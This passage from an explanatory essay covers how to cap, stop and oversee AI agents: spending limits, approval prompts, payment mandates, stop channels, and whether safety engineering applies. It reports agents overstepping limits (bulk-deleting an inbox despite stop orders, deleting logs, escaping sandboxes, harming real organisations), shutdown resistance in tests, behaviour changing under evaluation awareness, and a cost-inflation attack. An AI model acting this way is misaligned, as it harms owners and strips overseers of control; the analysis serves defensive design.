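The cumulative cap would have stopped the agent after about 36 seconds, and it is the only one of these limits that works when nobody is monitoring the agent. A rate-limited agent could spend $32,000 if it ran unnoticed for eight hours overnight. Like a limit on how fast an aircraft's stabilizer moves, a rate limit only gives people more time to intervene.

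A rate limit is useful even alongside a cumulative cap because it gives people time to notice a problem before the agent has used its whole budget. It also slows actions that cost nothing, such as sending emails.

The formula holds only if *v* is a true maximum. Starting a cloud server is one action, but the server keeps costing money until someone shuts it down. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that started five large Amazon servers for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, although Amazon later reduced it to $1,894. A limit of five actions an hour would not have prevented this. The owner needed to cap the running cost, or the size and number of servers.

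A spending cap doesn't limit harm that an agent can do without spending money. Anthropic's permission check once blocked Claude from shutting down processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of programs running together on a computer cluster. One command could have done far more damage than thousands of small purchases. For such actions, the owner has to limit how many things a command can affect, or withhold the permission.

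A spending cap has to count money the agent has committed as well as money it has already paid, as a broker's trading limits do. The software can do this by reserving the cost of each action before allowing it.

### Splitting payments and multiplying agents

An agent with a $200 limit on each payment can still spend $5,000 by making 25 payments. It may do this without intending to evade the limit, if it has to pay a $5,000 invoice and the payment tool accepts only $200 at a time. Trading firms have the same problem with limits on individual orders, as Knight Capital's losses showed.

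Per-task limits fail in a similar way. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that an OpenAI coding agent launched 826 additional tasks from a single prompt on 10 July 2026, at an estimated cost of $78,000. That averages about $94 a task, so a limit of $100 per task could have allowed most of the spending. The agent also deleted most of its logs, so spending records and counters need to be kept where the agent cannot change them.

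An attacker can exploit a system that limits only individual calls. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) reports on a study called *Beyond Max Tokens*, in which attackers lured agents into long chains of tool calls. This raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times, enough to turn a 5-cent query into one costing about $33. Because the agents still completed their tasks, checking their answers would not have revealed the attack, but a cap on the total cost of each query would have stopped it.

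The possible loss multiplies with the number of agents and accounts. If a company has 12 agents, and each can spend $1,000 a day from each of two accounts, together they can spend $24,000 a day. If agents can create more agents, the total has no fixed limit. The company needs a single counter that covers all agents and accounts, at a point every payment must pass through.

That counter must deduct each payment before checking the next request. Otherwise, if $400 remains and two agents check the balance at the same moment, each may spend $300, and together they will overspend by $200. One faulty agent can also use up the whole shared budget, so each agent should have a smaller cap of its own within the total.

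### Alerts and hard limits

A spending alert sends a message when spending passes a chosen figure but lets the agent's requests continue, while a hard limit rejects further requests. Both may appear under "budget" on a provider's billing page, so an owner can easily mistake an alert for a limit. The safest way to check is to set a very low figure on a test account, exceed it and see whether the next request fails.

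An alert can reduce only *t* in the loss bound, and only if somebody reads it and acts on it. Billing figures can lag behind actual use by hours. With figures an hour old, the ledger agent's owner would have received an alert only after the agent had spent the $50,000.

Alerts can still catch problems that a spending cap would miss. Mandiant advises watching for sudden changes in how much text a model takes in and produces, and for odd sequences of tool use, such as reading a database and then immediately calling an outside service. A data leak of that kind might cost only a few cents, too little to trigger the cap.

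A prepaid balance is a hard limit unless it refills automatically. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent belonging to Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing company Maxio. Whenever the agent's balance ran out, the system charged Jenkins's card another $1,000. The agent used up one refill over a weekend and started on the next. The original MCAS had a similar flaw, because an event bound to occur during a fault also renewed the system's allowance. Only a person who has looked at the spending should be able to renew an agent's budget.

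### Approval prompts

An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person allows or rejects its next action. The person can take as long as they need and can in principle stop any harmful action, whatever the action costs. But people see so many prompts that they stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 97% of permission prompts. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quoted an earlier figure of 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, though this may be because they wanted a different result, not because the plans were dangerous.

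In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier model, rather than the user, judges whether each action is safe or risky.

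| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier blocked 89% of the commands. If the testers had then reviewed every command it allowed, they would have caught only six more, raising the total to just under 90%.

The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes could not harm their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. But its figures from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions flagged by its safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is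 weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode.

A classifier separate from the model that proposes the actions can still make mistakes that a fixed spending cap cannot. The safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with commands designed to get past the classifier, which missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

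Approval prompts work better when they are rare and concern something important. Claude Code's auto mode switches to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and by then the person has a good reason to look closely. If nobody is there to answer, the software should refuse the action. According to Anthropic's documentation, unattended runs of Claude Code do this by default, rejecting any call that needs approval unless the owner has allowed it in advance.

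### Signed payment mandates

A shop or bank that receives a payment request from an agent cannot tell from the request alone whether the agent's user wanted the purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025, addresses this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines a Checkout Mandate for what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate for how it may pay.

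If the user is present, they see the final purchase and approve it directly. If not, they approve a set of constraints in advance. Suppose a user wants running shoes for at most $120 from any of five shops:

1. The shopping agent drafts "open" mandates containing these constraints.
2. A trusted screen shows them to the user for approval. Ordinary code must run this screen, without a language model.
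3. The signed mandates include an expiry time and the agent's public key, which lets others check the agent's signature and prevents a different agent from using the mandates.
4. The agent chooses a pair of shoes, and the shop sends it a signed record of the purchase.
5. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that purchase. They contain a hash of the shop's record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the price or the goods.
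6. The provider of the payment credential, such as a digital wallet, checks the Payment Mandate against the user's constraints before releasing the credential. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate in the same way before it completes the sale.
7. The agent receives signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

The checks in step 6 must also run in ordinary code, so a manipulated agent that tries to spend $300 or buy from a sixth shop will fail, however persuasive its request is. The protocol rightly treats the agent as a potential attacker, because strangers can influence it through text.

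Mandates cannot ensure that the purchase is good. A dishonest web page could persuade the agent to buy poor shoes for $119, and every check would pass. The agent also writes the constraints, so if it has misunderstood the user, the user can catch the mistake only by reading the trusted screen. That step gives little protection to someone who approves mandates as readily as Claude Code users approve commands.

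The agent could also spend $600 instead of $120 by using the same mandates at all five shops. AP2 therefore forbids an agent to present open mandates again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. But this rule relies on the agent to follow it, and AP2 treats the agent as untrusted. The rule protects the user reliably only if the credential provider also records which mandates the agent has used and refuses to accept them again. AP2 also recommends the shortest practical expiry time, which leaves less time for reuse. The specification does not cover one shopping agent passing its mandates to another.

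### Do tight limits make agents useless?

People use agents to avoid doing each step themselves, and every limit can interrupt the work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that running an agent in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, is safe but takes a lot of maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a company whose engineers hated approving every action, although the company considered skipping permissions altogether too dangerous. Jenkins thought the efficiency of the self-refilling agent was worth an occasional unexpected four-figure charge.

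Jenkins's view is reasonable if the surprise charges stay at four figures, but a wallet that keeps refilling doesn't keep them there. A cap of $5,000 a month would have allowed the same charges and prevented a much larger one.

A spending cap can usually be effective even if it is well above normal spending. The Mexican team that lost $82,000 normally spent $180 a month. A cap of $500 would have allowed almost three times its usual spending and prevented more than 99% of the loss. Generous caps are less effective for research or other work whose cost is hard to predict, because a cap high enough to avoid interruptions may also permit a serious loss.

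The owner can set the spending cap from the agent's records. Suppose an agent performs 200 tasks a day and 99% of them cost less than $20. A cap of $20 per task would interrupt about two tasks a day, few enough for a person to review carefully. Requiring approval for every command could produce hundreds of prompts a day, which few people would read carefully.

Limits that are too tight can also make an agent less safe, because a strict limit that people routinely bypass protects them less than a moderate one they leave on. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The crews of the steam locomotive *Tangmere* responded similarly to unwanted braking.

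Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The mode may not have caused the whole difference, because the most productive teams may have been the quickest to adopt it. Still, the figure suggests that checking an agent's actions need not slow it down much if the check interrupts people only when it finds something risky.

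A hard limit can itself cause harm by stopping an agent halfway through a task. If an agent runs out of budget after moving half the customer records from one database to another, neither database will be complete. The owner can reduce this risk by having the agent work in small batches that it can finish or undo, and by reserving part of the budget for finishing or undoing them. The agent should not be able to use this reserve for new work.

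## Stopping an AI agent that is already acting

Permissions and spending caps limit what an agent can do before someone intervenes, but its owner still needs a way to stop it. A stop channel is the path by which an order to stop reaches an agent or machine and takes effect. In a car with cruise control, the brake pedal provides one. An AI agent's owner may have only a chat window, where the order arrives as text that the agent's own language model has to interpret.

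### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate its owner's accounts and computer, and Yue had installed it on a Mac mini. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her account on his blog.

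A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task reaches that limit, the agent's software replaces the earlier text with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Yue had tried the same task for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which dropped her instruction to wait. Like Boeing's simulator trials of MCAS, her tests left out the condition that caused the failure.

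The agent began trashing emails in bulk. At 6:00 pm Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop and not do anything, and finally typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on until Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed its processes. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the agent had deleted her entire inbox, although one command in Yue's screenshot spared recent emails and those on a list to keep.

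### Why typing did not stop it

Yue tried to override the agent by messaging it, and killing its processes disengaged it. The override failed because her messages went through the model, which processed "STOP OPENCLAW" as one more piece of text alongside the task it was already carrying out. The flaw, as Lambert (2026) describes it in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, is that "the control and the actor live in the same location".

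OpenClaw's developer, Peter Steinberger, replied that the word "stop" alone would have halted the agent. The program evidently checked messages for certain stop phrases, and Yue's longer messages did not match. Steinberger's reply is a weak defence of the design, because the shortcut worked only for someone who knew the exact wording, and a person in a panic is likely to add other words. According to the Openclaw Newsletter, release 2026.2.24 recognised more stop phrases.

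A longer list of stop phrases catches more genuine orders but also causes more accidental stops, just as lowering the force needed to disconnect an autopilot does. For example, an owner who types "stop sending me the weather" does not want to halt everything. A separate stop button in the phone app would avoid this problem, and it would be a dedicated disconnect if it signaled the program running the agent rather than the model.

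The agent later told Yue that it had written a "hard rule" into its memory to show its plan and get explicit approval before acting, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. A rule in memory may last longer than a chat message, but a limit enforced by the email tool would be more reliable. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests by Palisade Research, so a stop channel should work whether or not the model cooperates.

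### OpenAI's failed shutdown

A stop channel that bypasses the model can still fail. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run in which an agent had gained unauthorised internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for about two and a half more hours until someone stopped it by hand.

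OpenAI had published a rule for such cases a month earlier in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A highest-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the September alert had that priority, the run went on for about two hours longer than the rule allowed.

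The rule is sensible because it makes stopping the default when people are unsure. But acknowledging an alert shows only that somebody has seen it. A reviewer who expects an automatic shutdown may also assume that it has happened, much as the operators at Three Mile Island wrongly assumed that their relief valve had closed. A reviewer's screen should therefore show whether the run is still active, as well as whether anyone has ordered it to stop.

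Stan (2026) reported the failure in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* while US lawmakers were pushing for AI "kill switches". OpenAI already had an automatic shutdown, so a law requiring only that a switch exist would not have helped. The law would also need to require evidence that the switch works.

### The 35-second halt

In November OpenAI described a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job (OpenAI's *Control Room*). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

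1. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as terminated, the software refuses the request.

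The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. Control Room covers all the company's research jobs on its most advanced models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes OpenAI's wider safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on that post, says training also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

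The order takes effect even if the agent ignores it or never receives it, because the system withholds the output the agent needs to continue. If Control Room fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns. A reactor's shutdown rods work on the same principle. But a fault in Control Room can halt every research job it covers, which may tempt staff to create a bypass.

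The 35 seconds begin only when someone or something orders the stop. If the reviewer in September had ordered one on acknowledging the alert, a working Control Room would have halted the run less than 19 minutes after the problem began. If the teams had first used their full 30 minutes, the halt would have come after about 46 minutes. Noticing and deciding, the first two terms of the time budget, take up nearly all of that time, so a faster halt would make little difference.

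However, a fast agent can do a lot in 35 seconds. At about 250 calls a minute, the ledger agent could have made another 146 calls and spent about $490 before stopping. Lambert mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and all its backups in April 2026 with a single call to a cloud provider. A stop order could not have undone that call, so the company needed to deny the agent permission to make it in the first place.

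Owners can gain time by delaying actions that are hard to reverse. Suppose an email gateway holds each outgoing message for two minutes, and a stop order takes 35 seconds to freeze the gateway. The order will stop every email the agent sent to the gateway in the 85 seconds before the order was issued, as well as any sent afterwards. The Daily Star describes an OpenClaw agent that sent more than 500 unwanted messages from a software engineer's iMessage account. A short delay could have stopped many of those messages if the engineer had noticed soon enough.

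### Who may order a stop

Alex Goryachev, who advises the California State University system on AI governance, says the question that comes up most in his sessions there is who has the standing to stop something that has already started, and "how fast can they be believed". He thinks most organisations have not answered it.

Anyone close enough to see the danger can press a factory's emergency stop, and this is a reasonable model for stopping an AI agent. The people able to stop an agent could include its owner, the staff on call and whoever runs the accounts it uses. Some of them will stop it unnecessarily, which is acceptable if stopping leaves the agent in a safe state and causes only a short delay. A hospital or power company may need tighter rules because an interruption could itself do harm.

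An automatic monitor should also be able to order a stop, since the agent may go wrong while everyone is asleep. The agent itself can safely have the same power, as long as it cannot cancel a stop or restart itself.

### What the order has to reach

Stopping the language model does not necessarily stop the programs it has started. One of the commands on Yue's screen included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. If an agent starts a script that deletes emails in a loop, the script can finish deleting them without any more output from the model. The stop order therefore has to end those programs too.

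Revoking the agent's passwords and keys at the email service or bank protects those accounts even if a program on the agent's computer keeps running. The revocation must also end sessions that are already open, because some services check a credential only at login. Changing a setting may not take effect while the agent is running. For example, the Openclaw Newsletter lists a proposed fix to make WhatsApp accounts stop when their owner disables them while OpenClaw is running.

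**Queued actions.** An agent may have scheduled emails for the morning or bank transfers for next week. Killing the agent doesn't cancel these actions, because they are no longer under its control. The stop order has to go to each service that has actions queued, and the service should hold them for review instead of deleting them, since some may be legitimate.

An AI agent can start sub-agents, each with its own process and possibly its own credentials. To stop them all, the controlling software can give every sub-agent the original task's ID and refuse all requests carrying that ID once a stop is ordered. Finding and stopping sub-agents one at a time is less reliable, because those still running may create more. The stop order must also block any program that automatically restarts crashed processes, or the agent may restart within seconds.

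### A half-completed payment run

Suppose an agent is paying 100 invoices of $1,000 each when the company's accountant notices something odd and orders it to stop. The agent marks an invoice as paid only after the bank confirms the payment. At the time of the order, the payments are in four states.

| Payments | Condition when the order arrives | If someone only kills the agent | What the stop channel should do |
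|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Confirmed by the bank | They remain paid | List them for review |
| 1 | Sent, with no reply yet | It may or may not go through | Ask the bank before doing anything else |
| 9 | Waiting at the bank until 5 pm | They go out at 5 pm | Hold them |
| 30 | Not started | They remain unpaid | Block them |

Killing the agent stops 30 payments, but $9,000 will still leave the account at 5 pm, perhaps after the accountant has gone home believing the problem is over. Restarting the agent is riskier. If it resumes with every invoice not marked as paid, it will send the last 40 payments and may pay 10 of those invoices twice. If it starts again from the top of the list, it may pay 70 invoices twice.

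A gateway between the agent and the bank can prevent this. When the stop order arrives, the gateway blocks new payments and sends the bank a request to hold the nine in its queue. It waits up to 30 seconds for the status of the payment in progress and then closes the connection, much like a category 1 stop on a machine. The gateway needs its own credential because revoking the agent's would otherwise prevent it from holding the queued payments or checking the one in progress.

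Each payment should also carry a reference that ordinary code derives from the invoice number, so the gateway can reject a second payment with the same reference. If the agent made up a new reference for each attempt, the duplicates would look like separate payments.

The next step depends on why the accountant intervened. If the agent had only become slow, the 60 confirmed payments are fine and the rest can go ahead after a check. If a fraudster had changed the suppliers' bank details, the company must immediately ask the bank to recall the confirmed payments. Holding the rest is right in both cases, so the accountant can order the stop before knowing the cause.

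Automatically reversing the whole run would be a mistake, because it would take money back from suppliers who were owed it. For other tasks, designers can arrange the steps so that an interruption at any point does little harm. An agent changing a traveller's flight, for example, should reserve the new seat before cancelling the old one. If it stops between the two steps, the traveller has two reservations to sort out, which is better than having none.

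### Restarting the agent

Like a machine after an emergency stop, an agent should stay stopped until a person has found out what went wrong and decided that it can resume. After the September failure, OpenAI said it would resume training only after confirming that the gap in its network controls was closed and doing more adversarial testing (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). TechSpot reports that the model involved will not resume training, and that OpenAI planned a new run with improvements to its alignment.

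Most owners will restart the same agent, so they have to decide what it should remember. With its old notes, the agent may continue the task that caused the trouble, but erasing them could destroy the evidence of why that happened. The owner can save a copy of the notes for the investigation and give the restarted agent a new statement of the task, including which steps are already complete. That statement should come from the bank's or email service's records, because the agent's notes may be wrong.

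### Testing the stop channel

A stop channel can break without anyone noticing, like the unconnected emergency button at Buncefield. Suppose software changes silently break it once a year on average. If the owner tests it every three months and repairs it immediately, it will be broken about 12% of the time. With weekly tests, that falls to about 1%. Testing after every significant change would catch many of these faults before the agent ran again.

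A useful test starts a harmless agent with two sub-agents, a running script and a message waiting in a queue. Someone who was not told about the test must then use a phone to stop the agent. The testers measure the time from the first sign of trouble until the last outside effect ends, and check that nothing restarts overnight. They should repeat the test with the monitoring system off and with the model in the middle of a long task, since Yue's agent was busy when she needed to stop it.

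## How far the engineering carries over to AI agents

Researchers in system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents across whole systems, think most of these methods will work on AI agents. Sceptics reply that the methods were developed for machines that fail in fixed ways, whereas a capable agent blocked by a limit may look for another way to reach its goal.

### The two positions

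Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, developed an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Earlier approaches focused on human error, broken components or safety culture, according to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026). In STAMP, accidents happen when the controls on a system fail to keep it within safe limits, which can occur even when every component works as designed. The Nagoya crash fits this model, since investigators found no malfunction that contributed to it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI and treats safety as a property of the technology together with the people and institutions around it.

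If hazards come from the whole system, people can control them by setting limits outside the part they don't understand. A payment cap, for example, holds whether the agent has misread an invoice, obeyed a malicious web page or set out to steal. People also don't have to estimate how often the agent will misbehave. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cites Leveson's argument that such probabilities are unknowable. Analysts using STAMP instead look for paths to a hazard under worst-case conditions and, where they can, redesign the system so that the hazard cannot arise.

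The sceptics can point out that MCAS did not switch to another way of lowering the nose when a crew turned off the electric trim. An agent that is good at solving problems may treat a blocked action as one more problem to solve. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, an Anthropic study, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) warn that models get better at escaping sandboxes as they become more capable, and can do more serious things once outside. An unchanged sandbox can therefore become less secure when its owner puts a newer model inside.

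Each position is right about some limits, depending on whether people can list the dangers in advance, whether the agent has a safe state, whether its protections fail independently, and whether the agent adapts to those protections.

### Listing the dangers in advance

Nobody can list every dangerous thing a general-purpose agent might do. An agent with 20 tools can use them in 3.2 million different five-step sequences, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool.

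Leveson and a colleague, John Thomas, developed a method that avoids this problem by starting from the harm. Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, and then draw the system as a set of controllers and the things they control. For an agent that pays invoices, the analysis might run as follows:

1. The loss is money that the company cannot recover.
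2. The hazard is a payment to someone the company has not approved.
3. The agent sends requests to a payment gateway, the gateway instructs the bank, and an accountant supervises both.
4. The gateway could cause the hazard by releasing a payment to an unknown account, or by letting the agent add a new payee.
5. The gateway must therefore pay only accounts on a list that the agent cannot edit.

The resulting rule covers all 3.2 million sequences, because every payment has to pass through the gateway.

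This works when people agree on what counts as a loss. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that engineers have traditionally used STPA for losses people agree on, such as an aircraft crash. Rules against misleading a customer or adding a subtle weakness to a program are harder to write, because the gateway would have to interpret the text. An agent that can run any command on a computer is hard to restrict for a similar reason, since permission to use that one tool allows almost everything.

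Analysts can also miss a hazard altogether. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends STAMP but concedes that its model of a system will always be partial. The safety argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests partly on the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient". Stating this assumption openly is good practice because reviewers can then challenge it, but no test can prove that a list of threats is complete.

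### Whether the agent has a safe state

Many agents are easier to stop safely than an aircraft. If an agent sorting invoices stops overnight, the remaining invoices can be sorted in the morning.

The advantage disappears when the agent controls something that needs continuous attention, such as the cooling of a chemical process. The plant then needs a simpler controller or a safety instrumented system to take over when the agent stops.

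Some harms, such as the publication of confidential files, also leave no safe state to return to. Anthropic's risk report assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, which is sensible because a stop channel helps mainly with the reversible ones.

### Whether the protections fail independently

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another, much as engineers fit a second valve in case the first one jams. The second model adds much less protection if both make the same mistakes, as with any common-cause failure.

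*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In a set of 71 models, where each question had three wrong answers, pairs agreed about 60% of the time on average, against a third for random choice among the wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the average was 42%, against about 13% for random choice.

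Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, so buying the checker from a different company should help a little. However, more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

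These figures measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong, so they can't be converted directly into β, the share of faults that disable both of two protections. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The models date from about 2023 and 2024. Today's models are much more accurate, which, on this evidence, could make their remaining errors more alike.

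Later studies found the same problem in other settings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge, at grading work against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and paying for a vendor's higher tier did not remove the correlation. Some of these "errors" may reflect disagreement among the human raters whose grades were treated as correct. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that adding judges helps less than one would expect from their number.

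Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1 task out of 100, and each checker misses 10% of those mistakes. In the last column, half of the mistakes that a checker misses are ones that every checker would miss. (All these figures are invented.)

| Checkers | Harm gets through if misses are independent | Harm gets through if half the misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 task in 1,000 | 1 task in 1,000 |
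| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

If the checkers all miss the same errors, the third is almost useless, although a company that assumed their misses were independent would expect it to make the system ten times safer.

Checking for contradictions can reveal some errors even when the right answer isn't known. If a model accepts both a statement and its opposite, it must be wrong about one of them. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* shows that this check misses mistakes that several models share and make consistently.

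A human checker differs from a model more than a second model does, but is still not fully independent of it. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the testers caught only six of the ones the classifier allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. The most likely reason is that some commands look harmless to both people and models.

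Protections can also fail together from a cause unrelated to how models think. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The same outside partner built all four test environments. Each time, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The error removed the barrier to the internet and made the instructions false, so the model had less reason to be careful.

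Anthropic's first search for such incidents relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth one. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no further incidents as serious. Scanning for web addresses first is a good design because it does not rely on a model to judge whether another model behaved badly, although the later review still relied on Claude to judge Claude.

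### Whether the agent adapts to the limit

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is better evidence for the sceptics than Anthropic's four incidents, because OpenAI's models got through an existing barrier, while in Anthropic's incidents the barrier was missing.

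Anthropic's Siren evaluation measures how often a model reaches outside its sandbox. It gives the model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful outside. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but then behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a narrower measure, the use of credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 did this in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

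The improvement since Mythos 5 is large, but these rates do not predict how often models will leave a well-built sandbox during ordinary work. The scenarios make leaving easy and tempting, which raises the rates. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026, on the forum LessWrong) quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let that affect a choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic has published little about whether suspecting a test makes the model behave better or worse.

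Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, made models reach outside it up to 96% less often. This suggests that many of these models had not known where the boundary was and were not determined to escape. But a description works only if the model cooperates, so it cannot replace a barrier.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents to weak operational security and to models that engaged in motivated reasoning and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both sides of the dispute can use this explanation. A properly closed network would have prevented the incidents whatever the models were inclined to do, but models with these inclinations will keep testing the controls that keep the network closed.

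Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) shows the same inclination in a case where the model had no barrier to defeat. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, with the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

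Repeated attempts also make an escape more likely. Suppose an agent finds and uses a flaw in its sandbox in one run out of 10,000. A person who runs one agent a day has about a 4% chance of an escape in a year, while a company that runs 1,000 a day has a 95% chance within a month. An agent that deliberately searches for flaws will escape sooner.

Engineers have experience with people who work around limits. The crew of *Tangmere* opened a valve to release unwanted brakes, and the attackers at the petrochemical plant targeted the safety controllers themselves. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that Leveson and William Young extended STPA to cybersecurity. The sceptics are therefore wrong that the whole approach assumes a fixed fault. But their objection holds for reliability figures based on accidental failures, which nobody should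 quote for a barrier that an agent might attack.

An external limit carries over best when it is out of the agent's reach, like a spending cap that the bank enforces. A limit in software that the agent can reach needs new tests for each more capable model, because results from the previous model may no longer apply.

### Standards for AI and functional safety

The main international document on combining AI with safety systems is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It covers using AI inside a safety function, using a conventional safety function to protect equipment that AI controls, and using AI to help design safety functions. The second is the same idea as a run-time monitor and is the easiest of the three to verify.

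TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. A joint ISO and IEC committee is developing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. Part 1 will contain the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. The committee registered ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* in May 2024. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

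According to BSI, the British standards body, the new series discusses in general terms how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. IEC 61508 mostly leaves this subject out. But a manufacturer designing a product today has no finished requirements to follow.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, whose uses could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the Act's rule on human oversight. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

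- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The words "in a safe state" are the most valuable part of the rule because they prevent a provider from complying just by cutting the power. Article 14 sets no time limit for the stop and does not require the stop command to bypass the model, so a button that sends the model a message could arguably qualify, although that arrangement failed in the OpenClaw case. The technical standards that are supposed to fill in these details are late.

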